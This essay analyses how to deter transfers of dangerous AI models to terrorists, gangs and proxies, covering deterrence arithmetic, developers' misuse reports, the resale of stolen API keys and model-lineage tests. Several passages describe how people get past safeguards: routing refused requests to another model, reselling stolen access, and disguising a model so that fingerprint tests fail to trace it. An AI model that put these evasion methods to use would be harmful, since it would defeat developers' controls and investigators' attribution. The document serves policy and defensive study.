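# Deterring the transfer of dangerous AI models and capabilities to non-state groups

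## What counts as a transfer, and how deterrence is meant to stop one

Deterring AI transfer means making the holders of dangerous AI models expect to lose more than they gain by letting those models reach non-state groups. A non-state group is any organisation or individual outside government, such as a terrorist network, a criminal gang, a militia that fights on a state's behalf, or a person acting alone. The holders are mostly companies, under the jurisdiction of the states where they operate. Few writers have addressed the subject directly. Most of the relevant thinking comes from work on nuclear terrorism and cyberattack, and some comes from the economics of law enforcement. Not all of it applies to AI models, because anyone can copy them.

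### Weights, access and uplift

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national AI policy, adds that they can also remove the safeguards and make the model more capable in harmful fields, with no oversight from the original developer.

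A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights to itself. Customers get hosted access, which means they use the model on someone else's computers, where the provider can log requests, refuse them or cut the customer off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. A provider can end hosted access once it learns who a customer really is, but nobody can recall a downloaded file. But a group with only hosted access might use distillation to build a weaker copy that it could keep after losing access. Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's outputs, so that the new model acquires some of the existing one's abilities.

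The danger of a transfer depends on uplift, which is how much more harm a group could do with the model than without it. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings collection by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, counts as uplift both speeding up or scaling up what a group can already do and giving it new abilities. Uplift depends on the expertise and tools a group already has or can get. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise when it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear what a similar group could do with step-by-step technical help. A group would gain less from the same model if it already employed good chemists or could download a model nearly as capable.

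### Five kinds of transfer

A transfer is any act or failure by a holder that puts a dangerous model or capability in a non-state group's hands. The supplier is the state, company or person it came from, knowingly or not. These definitions cover very different conduct, and a threat that might stop a government from arming a militia would not obviously work on a company with weak security.

| Kind of transfer | What the supplier intends | What the supplier knows | What a threat could change |
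|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate gift | That this group should have the capability | Who the recipient is, and usually the purpose | The decision to give |
| Sale | To earn money | Anything from the buyer's full identity to a false name | The decision to sell, and the checks on buyers |
| Open release | That everyone should have the model | That some users may be hostile, but not which | The decision to publish |
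| Negligent leak | To keep the model | That its security is weak, or it would know if it looked | Spending on security |
| Theft despite reasonable care | To keep the model | Perhaps nothing until a copy turns up | Little on the supplier's side; the threat has to reach the thief |

Many leaks involve a thief, so whether a leak counts as negligence or theft depends on how much care the holder took, and somebody has to judge that. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell 2008) compares two liability rules. Under strict liability, an offender pays whenever harm occurs, and the authority need only measure the harm. Under fault-based liability, the offender pays only if its conduct fell below a standard, so the authority must set the standard and then find out whether the offender met it. A negligence doctrine, which holds suppliers responsible for leaks they failed to prevent, involves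 the same two steps. Between states, this would presumably require a shared standard of adequate security for model weights and some way to check whether a foreign laboratory met it.

Polinsky and Shavell also distinguish penalties for harm, such as fining a firm for a chemical spill, from penalties for the risky act, such as fining it earlier for keeping a substandard tank. The earlier fine can be smaller because it need only match the act's expected harm, which helps when the actual harm would exceed everything the offender owns. Liability for a mass-casualty attack would bankrupt almost any company, so there is a fair case for punishing companies that guard model weights carelessly before anything has leaked.

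### Why the threat goes to the supplier

Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gain from an act, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. Both depend on the person weighing the consequences and the chances of success. In *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, the political scientist Morgan (2011) thought it would be hard to find worse subjects for deterrence than many modern terrorists. Some do not fear death, and some welcome retaliation because they expect it to spread hatred of their enemy. They also lack the kind of accumulated assets that states and regimes stand to lose. Morgan had little more faith in denial because he judged defences against terrorists far too porous.

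He proposed aiming deterrence instead at the people who make an attack possible through financing, supplies or transport, deliberately or inadvertently, including states and their officials. They are easier to catch and persuade than the attackers. This part of the argument carries over to AI fairly well, because states and companies have something to lose. A state has territory, while a company has premises, bank accounts and customers, and its staff have careers.

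Other parts apply poorly to AI. Morgan compared his approach to the way governments fight insurgents, by cutting them off from resources to isolate them. That works against people who need resupply, but a group with a copy of a model's weights needs nothing more from the supplier. It still needs computing power, which it can rent or buy elsewhere. The supplier also keeps the model after sharing the weights, whereas a state that hands over a nuclear weapon has one fewer. The threat must therefore deter the supplier before the handover, which is quick and easy to carry out.

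### The supplier's calculation

Six quantities describe the supplier's position:

- B is the gain from the transfer: money, a proxy's success, or the expense and delay saved by lax security.
- K is the loss the supplier risks in any case, such as the recipient turning on it.
- p is the chance that investigators identify the supplier.
- r is the chance that someone punishes it once they have.
- C is the cost of that punishment to the supplier.
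- f is the chance that it suffers the punishment without having transferred anything.

The two choices open to the supplier are then worth:

Transfer: B − K − p × r × C

No transfer: −f × C

Holding back is the better choice when the second line is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

**(p × r − f) × C + K > B**

The arithmetic assumes a supplier that weighs gains and losses evenly and suffers equally from deserved and undeserved punishment. A very similar condition appears in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), a mathematical model of cyberattacks in which the defender sees only noisy evidence of who struck. In that model, an attacker strikes when his gain exceeds the increase in his chance of retaliation that striking causes, regardless of the total chance of retaliation.

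The left-hand side is smaller for a negligent leak. A careless holder chooses only a higher risk of a leak, so the threatened punishment and K both count only in proportion to that added risk. A penalty large enough to stop a deliberate gift may be far too small to make a firm spend money on security.

Denial lowers **B**. For example, a sponsor gains little from giving a proxy a model that the proxy lacks the chips to run. Rewards also affect **B**, and Morgan notes that threats work better alongside incentives that make the status quo easier to accept.

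**K**, the supplier's own loss from a transfer, can deter without any threat if the supplier understands its exposure. Chan's case for American and Chinese cooperation rests on K, since an AI-enabled attack could damage infrastructure and public safety in both countries. But K excludes harm to others, and a company deciding whether to publish a model does not necessarily bear the harm that a stranger does with it on another continent.

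Specialists in cyber conflict worry most about the term **p**. Baliga and colleagues open with a remark by William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defence, that a missile comes with a "return address" and a computer virus generally does not. Attribution is harder still for AI transfers, because investigators must connect an attack to a group and then the group's model to a supplier. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet contrast nuclear attacks, which satellites and forensics make very hard to hide, with the cyber and biological weapons that AI might help create, some of which are slow to show their effects. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves open whether AI will make attribution easier or harder. AI can sift large amounts of evidence, but attribution gets harder if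 many attackers use similar tools or if AI can imitate another attacker's style.

**r** depends on whether the threatener would carry out the threat. Baliga and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that a defender who knew the culprit would want to retaliate, and they list reasons why it might: to disrupt an attack under way, to build a reputation, or to satisfy a taste for vengeance. The disruption motive is weak after a transfer of weights, since punishing the supplier does not bring the copy back. It is stronger with hosted access, because a punished supplier can still cut the group off from the model.

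**C** varies with what the supplier has to lose. Baliga and colleagues suggest that North Korea may be bolder in cyberspace than the United States because it has no vulnerable technology sector for an enemy to disrupt. When f is zero, a larger C can fully make up for a lower p, since halving p and doubling C leaves the left-hand side of the condition unchanged. When f is above zero, the same change weakens deterrence, because a larger C also adds to what an innocent supplier expects to suffer. Polinsky and Shavell trace to the economist Gary Becker the idea that a higher fine can offset a lower chance of detection, keeping deterrence the same at less expense. But Morgan concludes from the evidence on actual policing that severe punishments do little to deter people who believe they will not be caught, and that certainty of punishment matters more than severity. If he is right, spending money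 on tracing models deters more than making harsher threats.

**f** is the easiest term to overlook. If a state expects sanctions whether or not it has supplied anyone, it gains nothing by holding back. Adding a percentage point to f weakens deterrence exactly as much as taking one off p × r. Polinsky and Shavell find the same effect in court, where convicting innocent people narrows the gap between the fine an offender expects and the fine a law-abiding person expects. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note that, in the standard theory, a wrongful conviction harms deterrence as much as a wrongful acquittal. If f equaled p × r, the size of the punishment would not affect deterrence, and if f were higher, harsher punishment would make transfer *more* attractive. Baliga and colleagues rule out this last case by assuming that signs of an attack are at least as likely when the suspect is guilty as when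 it is innocent. That assumption might fail if a supplier is skilled at planting evidence on others.

Investigators sometimes blame the wrong party for an attack. In 1998, the US Department of Defense found intruders in military networks while it was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. AI adds another way to blame the wrong party. A group that one supplier turns away may get a comparable model from another and attack anyway, which would leave the supplier that refused among the suspects.

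So r and f tend to rise together, because a government that punishes on weak evidence punishes more guilty suppliers and more innocent ones. A coalition makes this choice partly through its voting rule. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models how allies decide when to retaliate and finds a tradeoff between credible deterrence and the risk of escalation. Morgan states that, in practice, a threat must come with a believable assurance that those who comply will not suffer the threatened harm anyway.

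### How *Superintelligence Strategy* divides the work

The best-known attempt to bring deterrence into AI policy reserves it for rival great powers rather than non-state groups. Hendrycks and colleagues (an AI-safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the then head of the data company Scale AI) call their central idea mutual assured AI malfunction. Under this idea, a state that seeks unilateral dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with espionage and covert tampering and escalating if necessary to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Each power holds back because it knows the others can do this.

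*Superintelligence Strategy* prescribes nonproliferation against what it calls rogue actors. It argues that threats can constrain a superpower's intent, but rogue actors are less predictable, so states must limit what those actors are capable of. Licensing, inspections and chips that report their location would keep advanced processors from smugglers. Better security at AI companies would protect model weights. Refusal training, filters and customer identity checks would keep users of hosted models from accessing dangerous capabilities. The paper's overview of threats pairs "terrorism" with nonproliferation and "destabilizing superweapons" with deterrence.

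Little in this scheme is aimed at deterring suppliers, though parts of it could have that effect. Anyone caught with diverted chips would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments. Developers would be presumed partly responsible when someone uses their systems to cause significant harm, such as building a weapon of mass destruction. Both proposals raise r and C for companies. For governments, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on K. They argue that even bitter rivals gain little if terrorists hold these tools, so self-preservation should lead them to cooperate.

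That is probably right about the United States or China deliberately making a transfer to a group neither can control, but it is less convincing elsewhere. A state may trust its proxy, or believe that the proxy will only ever target others. Hendrycks and colleagues count "small pariah states" among the rogue actors, alongside terrorist groups, and so treat them as recipients to be denied the technology. But a pariah state that obtained a model would also be a supplier, with territory and a leadership that others could threaten. Self-preservation also does not prevent carelessness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Russia after the Soviet collapse, which had strong reasons to guard its enriched uranium but left some of it unsecured until Nunn–Lugar, an American assistance programme, provided money and expertise.

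Their advice on security adds to the number of possible suppliers. They consider it implausible to protect weights against the most capable states, and recommend defending only against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders. If so, several governments may come to hold the same stolen model, each guarding it as it chooses, and sabotaging one country's next project would not remove the copies the others already have. Generous and colleagues doubt that restriction can hold in any case, because safeguards are brittle, open models are not far behind the best closed ones, and the United States cannot control what foreign developers release. If they are right, the case for threatening suppliers is stronger, but the threats are also harder to carry out, since every additional holder of a comparable model lowers p and gives the guilty supplier someone else to blame.

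## Identifying likely recipients and routes

Threatening a supplier helps only if a non-state group could not easily get the same capability elsewhere. An analyst therefore lists the groups that might want a dangerous model, works out what each could do with one, and looks for the easiest way each could get it.

### What each group wants and could use

A group needs computing power, skill and sometimes materials to do harm with a model. If it uses a hosted model, it needs almost no computing power of its own. Small open-weight models run on a good home computer, but the largest need a server with specialised processors. Materials matter a great deal for a bomb or a pathogen but hardly at all for a cyberattack.

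Most terrorist organisations want publicity, recruits and political change, and they already have weapons that serve those ends. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Byman and Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade to guns and several types of bomb. It describes terrorist groups as conservative about technology, because a failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose the whole network. Such groups tend to adopt tools already on general sale. The Islamic State's Khorasan branch, for example, has reportedly run AI courses for its propaganda arm since 2023. Few members are scientists or engineers, so a typical group could use AI more easily for translation, propaganda and fraud than for weapons design. Many groups also would not want an epidemic to kill their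 own supporters.

Apocalyptic cults lack that last restraint. They are rare, but one with money and educated members could make use of far more capability than an ordinary terrorist cell. According to CSIS, Aum Shinrikyo had numerous scientists and engineers but still achieved only limited weaponisation. Hendrycks and colleagues instead stress its limited expertise. Both descriptions could be true if its members had scientific training but no experience of the particular work. Patient expert advice would probably help such a group more than any other, since it already has somewhere to work and people who can follow the advice.

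Criminal gangs want money, so they have much more use for hacking and fraud than for weapons of mass destruction. Neither hacking nor fraud requires physical materials, so a gang can start using a model at once. A gang that steals access to a model may also resell it to buyers whose aims it never learns, which makes it a supplier as well as a recipient.

State proxies often have better weapons and materials than other non-state groups because their sponsors arm them, usually to hurt an enemy while denying responsibility. Hezbollah, which Iran supports, already uses drones and precision-guided munitions. A group with such weapons could apply AI to guidance software or target selection, and might run it on its sponsor's computers.

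Hackers for hire already have skills and equipment, so a model mainly adds speed and volume. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes several commercial operators in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites, apparently for paying clients whom Anthropic could not identify. In such cases one party uses the model and another wants the harm, so a threat that deters one may not deter the other.

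A lone individual has the least money and help, but getting a model takes little money. Chan puts the price of access to frontier models at several hundred dollars. Lacking practice, equipment or nerve is a larger obstacle. CSIS notes that untrained attackers frequently fail through stress, inexperience or poor planning. But it also worries about people the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremists, who hate society at large and, like apocalyptic cults, have no supporters to lose.

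### Six routes and their suppliers

Besides the five kinds of transfer, hosted access gives a group a sixth route to a model. It may involve several suppliers at once: the developer that runs the model, a customer whose credentials were stolen, and a reseller of those credentials. A group may also need only an ordinary account. Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main accused in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, a man linked to al-Qaeda in the Indian Subcontinent, used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make an explosive device.

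The ratings in this table are rough judgements of what each kind of group could realistically do now.

| Recipient | State's gift | Sale by a firm or insider | Open download | Hosted access | Leak | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist organisation | Unlikely without a sponsor | Unlikely | Easy | Easy | Possible | Unlikely |
| Apocalyptic cult | Very unlikely | Possible, through a member on the staff | Easy | Easy | Possible | Unlikely |
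| Criminal gang | Unlikely | Possible | Easy | Easy, and well documented | Possible | Possible |
| State proxy | Possible | Possible, through a front company | Easy | Easy | Possible | More likely by its sponsor |
| Hackers for hire | Possible, from a client state | Possible | Easy | Easy | Possible | Possible |
| Lone individual | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Easy | Easy | Possible | Unlikely, except for an insider |
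| *Likely supplier* | Sponsor government | Developer, vendor or employee | Whoever publishes the weights | Developer, careless customer or reseller | Holder with weak security | Holder that took reasonable care |
| *Would threats work on the supplier?* | Often, if investigators can trace the gift | Usually, through ordinary law | Only before publication | Partly on developers and customers, rarely on underground resellers | Partly, through penalties for carelessness | Hardly; the threat must reach the thief |

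A model that is easy to get may still be too weak for what a group wants. On 26 May 2026, CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most are presumably no help to anyone planning a mass-casualty attack. But CSIS, like Generous and colleagues, thinks the newest are probably not far behind the large companies' models. CSIS also points out that independent developers have had little incentive to build in safeguards.

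### What developers have caught

Most public evidence of misuse comes from AI companies' threat reports. A company can monitor its own service but not the models people download and run elsewhere, so its reports contain a good deal about hosted access and very little about downloaded models. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found and warns that they are not typical. Readers therefore can't tell from these reports which route is most common.

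The best-documented misuse is cybercrime. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. In November 2025, Google described underground markets selling AI tools for phishing, malware and finding software flaws. In May 2026, alongside Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google announced the first case it had identified of an attacker using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this.

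Some of these attackers worked alone. In spring 2026, one French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist also built a search engine that used tens of millions of stolen records to look up a political movement's associates by name. Anthropic concludes from such cases that the sophistication of an attack is no longer enough to tell whether a state or an individual is behind it. Anthropic selected the cases itself, but a single person would have struggled to run a campaign of that size a few years ago.

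Anthropic also found a cell in northern Yemen developing guided rockets and missiles, one with a stated range goal above 2,000 kilometres. It does not name the group behind the cell. The engineers already had hardware and relevant expertise, and used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. Within hours of an apparently failed test firing, the engineers asked Claude why it had failed. By the time Anthropic banned their accounts, they had built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude. Ending hosted access therefore does not remove what a group has already made.

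There is less evidence of groups stealing the models themselves. In February 2026, Google reported seeing no direct attacks on frontier models by the advanced, persistent hacking groups that usually work for states, although private firms often tried to copy its models through their outputs (Google 2026). By the second quarter, Google was seeing state-sponsored spies and extortion gangs increasingly target proprietary models and research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to gain access to an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the attacker stole working keys to existing models from one company.

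### The market in stolen access

API keys for AI models have become a commodity. An API key is a string of characters that lets software use a paid service on a customer's account, so anyone who holds it can run the model at that customer's expense. The security firm Sysdig named the misuse of these keys "LLMjacking" in 2024. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told journalists that his team had seen only a few incidents at the start of 2026 but now saw a real ecosystem, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. The average price of AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled during the year.

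Google published its main findings on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes break-ins at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in one day, and some bills reached $1 million before the intruders lost access.

Google found that some criminals break into companies and collect keys, while others pool the keys and sell subscriptions. One such subscription service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, when a comparable legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Someone supplying Jet Night with keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need to sell around 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in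 that much, so it could hardly have charged so little if it had paid for the access itself. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, mentions discounts of up to 97 per cent and sellers who promise a free replacement if a developer blocks the account. It adds that criminals and state-linked groups have also installed their own models on companies' hacked servers, which gives a group that has downloaded a model the computing power it lacks to run it.

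Not all the buyers are criminals. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the wider grey market to high prices and regional restrictions on access to the leading models. A terrorist could hide among customers who only want a cheaper subscription or live where access is restricted. A stolen key would hide the terrorist further, because the activity would appear to come from the key's owner.

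For deterrence purposes, the company that lost the key is an unwilling supplier. It already has a reason to be careful, since it receives the bill. But the bill depends on how much computing the intruder used, so it could be as high for help with homework as for help with ransomware. A penalty for carelessness would have to give the company a reason to consider harm to other people too. The resellers are much harder to threaten because they use aliases and can return under new ones.

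Buyers cannot rely on resold access either. Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had found the break-ins and cancelled their keys. Another reseller, run by Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap Claude access but secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' credentials. Such access may be enough for a few days of hacking, but a group planning a long weapons project would have good reason to prefer a model it can keep.

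### Scientists using banned routes

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of use that could support biological weapons work. They involve working scientists, most of them linked to state research programmes, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The cases provide little evidence about what terrorists are doing, but they show how determined users get around a developer's controls.

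Anthropic's filters blocked requests related to a grant application for research that would make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Its investigators then found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developers had set it up to use a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Chan calls switching models to avoid refusals "safety arbitrage" and proposes common American and Chinese safety guidelines to prevent it.

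The filters did better against a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. They limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another case, a reseller's customer took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, using Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model. The filters did not intervene because the proposal focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

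The last two cases were toxin projects, which went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were experts designing new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

### How much a novice gains

The scientists in those cases had training and, in some cases, access to laboratories. Most non-state groups have neither, so the danger of their obtaining a model depends largely on whether it can make up for missing training. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one that could use AI models and one that had only the internet. Both groups worked in a laboratory on tasks that together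 resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a large effect. By a rough calculation from those counts, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with AI almost doubling the completion rate or greatly reducing it.

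The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent). Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models of the time did not substantially increase novices' ability to complete the whole procedure but might have given a modest benefit.

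This is good evidence against the claim that any amateur with a mid-2025 chatbot could make a virus. It does not show how much an Aum-like team with trained scientists would gain, or how much a novice would gain from a newer model. Anthropic says that tests clearly placed its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

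### Modest gains or a wider field

CSIS expects AI to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to greatly increase the number of sophisticated attacks. A model can organise information and answer questions, but a complex attack also takes trust, money, secrecy and experience. For biological weapons, a group would need laboratories, materials and practical knowledge gained by doing the work.

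Chan is more worried, arguing that AI may give small groups without experts, or even individuals, capabilities once limited to large military organisations. Models could guide a non-expert through obtaining materials and making a biological agent, and could help with dispersal, which he considers a key bottleneck. O'Hanlon, replying to him in the same collection, agrees about the danger and adds that laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear programmes, which have large, distinctive sites. Qi, a Chinese participant, thinks the risk is greatest where several weaknesses coincide, such as when a capable design tool is available in a place with poor laboratory oversight and easy access to materials across a border.

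The two sides differ mainly over what holds attackers back. A model that supplies knowledge removes the obstacle if attackers lack knowledge, but helps much less if they lack practical skill and organisation. The novice trial supports CSIS's view on biology, at least for models of that period. Chan's view fits cyberattacks better, because a model can do much of the work itself and the attacker needs no laboratory. The hacktivist who got inside 14 organisations, for example, appears to have gained more than a modest improvement in capability.

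They also concern different attackers. CSIS's argument about cautious organisations with few resources is persuasive for the groups behind most terrorist attacks. It is weaker for a rich cult, as CSIS partly acknowledges when it calls for vigilance about small chances of catastrophe. A policy meant to prevent mass deaths should therefore focus less on how much the average terrorist gains and more on the few groups that want to kill indiscriminately and have the means to use expert help.

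### Planning for the wrong transfer

A group that wants an AI model doesn't need a state to supply it, because it can download one or buy stolen access for $60 a month. Even the missile engineers in northern Yemen, who had an advanced weapons programme to run, did their programming with a commercial American product. The most common mistake in thinking about these groups is to plan for a hostile state deliberately giving one of them a dangerous model. Thinking about nuclear terrorism encourages this mistake. No terrorist group can produce its own enriched uranium, so it can only get some if a state gives it away or fails to secure it, and threatening states therefore covers most of the problem.

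CSIS expects state sponsors to prefer limited, deniable help, and to worry that a group with advanced AI might develop capabilities its sponsor did not anticipate. The most useful help a sponsor can add is what a group cannot download, such as computing power, trained advisers, weapons parts and intelligence on targets. Monitoring only for model transfers would miss all of these.

A transfer from a state would matter most if the state held a model far more dangerous than any publicly available one, or if the group needed a strong model that no provider could monitor or switch off. In other cases, the analyst should ask what the group would do if the state refused. If the group would download a similar model or buy a stolen access key instead, deterring the state would achieve little, and the effort should go towards those who publish the models and secure the keys.

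## Tracing a model or capability to its supplier

To connect a supplier to an attack, investigators have to find out who carried it out, whether the attackers used AI, which model they used and who supplied it. Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others. Police could arrest a bomber within hours and never learn that he took advice from a chatbot. Engineers could identify the model on his laptop without knowing how it got there.

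| Question | Useful evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack? | Intercepted messages, informants, seized phones and computers, account and payment records | The attacker uses other people's accounts and servers |
| Did the attacker use AI? | Provider logs, prompts saved on a seized machine, marks hidden in a model's output, unusual speed and volume | Advice given during planning may leave nothing at the scene |
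| Which model was it? | Provider logs, model files on a seized machine, fingerprints and lineage tests | The attacker alters the model or switches between several |
| Who supplied it? | Provider, download and payment records, intelligence on the supplier, a mark unique to one holder's copy | Many people hold identical copies |

### What logs and seized machines reveal

Hosted access leaves the best records. The provider can usually look up the prompts and the model that answered them, and it knows that it supplied the model. But if the attacker used a stolen account, the account and payment details may identify the account's owner instead.

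Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who had copied Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered him, downloaded his whole working directory and gave it to the security researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions with his prompts. His copy of Claude had belonged to a software developer, so Anthropic's account records would presumably have led investigators to the developer first. He had several other stolen copies in storage. The attacker revealed his identity by asking Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it and later confirming his home internet address. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

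Another exposed server, which held more than 13,000 files, showed that a large credential-theft operation had used Claude Code, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*. Both discoveries depended on attackers being careless with a server, and competent groups can't be expected to make that mistake.

### How lineage tests work

When a group runs its own copy of a model, there are no provider logs, so investigators need the model itself or at least a way to send it questions. If the group hasn't altered the model's files, comparing them with those of known models will identify it. If the group has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new material), investigators need a test of whether it descends from a known model.

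*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) divides methods for tracing a model into watermarks and fingerprints. A watermark is a signal that a developer builds into a model's weights or behaviour, so it only helps with models marked in advance. A fingerprint is a distinctive pattern that arises naturally during development. Some fingerprinting methods examine the model's weights or internal activity, while others, called black-box methods, use only its answers to questions. Black-box methods work in more situations but are harder to make reliable.

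The black-box test that Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed has three steps:

1. Give the suspect model and its supposed parent the same short, random pieces of text, and count how often they choose the same next word or word fragment.
2. Do the same with the suspect and several unrelated models, because even unrelated models agree some of the time.
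3. Declare a match only if the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated models.

The test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true descendants among more than 600 models from Hugging Face, and 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct. The largest model had 4 billion parameters (individual weights), which is small by current standards.

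Stemma, the newer test, looks for shared mistakes. Two good models may both answer a multiple-choice question correctly without being related, but the same odd mistake suggests common descent. Stemma therefore selects questions on which the source model strongly favors the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, and unrelated models seldom choose that answer. In one illustration with 40 selected questions, a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model Qwen-2.5-7B gave its parent's answer 39 times, while an unrelated model did so 10 times. With 40 random questions, the counts were closer, at 32 and 21.

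Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. In a separate trial that varied how people had set up the models for use, it detected 93.5 per cent with the same false-alarm rate. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to leave enough of the original model for a good test to identify it.

Distillation is probably harder to detect. A distilled model can start from different weights and learns from the original only through its outputs, so it may not make the same odd mistakes. Stemma's overall detection rate covers many kinds of alteration, so its rate on distilled models may differ. Even a correct match would show only that someone trained on the original's outputs, which a customer could have collected without the developer's consent. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy fine-tuning can hide which model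 another was derived from, and that models trained on similar data can look related when they are not.

Both teams assume that nobody has altered the model to fool their test. That assumption is reasonable in most licensing disputes, but not when a state plans to deny a transfer. The state would have a strong reason to disguise the model first, and because Zhang and colleagues have released Stemma as open source, it could use Stemma to test the disguise before handing the model over.

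Stemma also needs the probabilities that the source model assigns to possible answers, so investigators could not fingerprint a closed model without help from its developer or someone else with that access. They would be unlikely to get this help from a government that had secretly trained the model.

### What a match proves

Suppose investigators recover a model and think it equally likely to descend from any of ten known models. They run a lineage test against one of the ten and get a match. The test detects 95 per cent of true matches and wrongly flags 2 per cent of unrelated models.

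Before the test, the chance that this was the source was 10 per cent. A true match had a probability of 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, and a false one had a probability of 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018. The chance that the match is true is therefore 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.018), or about 84 per cent. The answer changes a good deal with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Chance that the matched model is the source |
|---|---|
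| Ten candidates, as above | 84% |
| A hundred equally likely candidates | 32% |
| Ten candidates, but a disguise cuts detection to 30% | 63% |
| Ten candidates, but imitation raises false matches to 20% | 35% |
| Investigators test all ten, and only this one matches | 99% |

The figures for disguise and imitation are invented because the published tests do not cover deliberate deception. The last row assumes the test's errors on different models are independent. Every row assumes the true source is among the candidates, which might be wrong if a government has a model that nobody else knows about.

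Investigators may identify a model with certainty and still learn almost nothing about who supplied it. Suppose the model is openly downloadable, and that before the match they put the chance that a particular state gave it to the group at 5 per cent. They would get the same match whether the state sent the file or a member of the group downloaded it, so the chance would stay at 5 per cent even with a better lineage test.

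A match is more useful when few parties have the model. If a closed model's only holders are its developer and three governments that stole it, a match leaves four suspects. The developer could in principle put a different watermark in each authorised copy, so that a leaked copy could be traced to one office or contractor. But a copy stolen from that holder would carry the same watermark, so the watermark could identify where the leak happened without showing whether the holder was malicious, careless or unlucky.

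### The nuclear case for optimism

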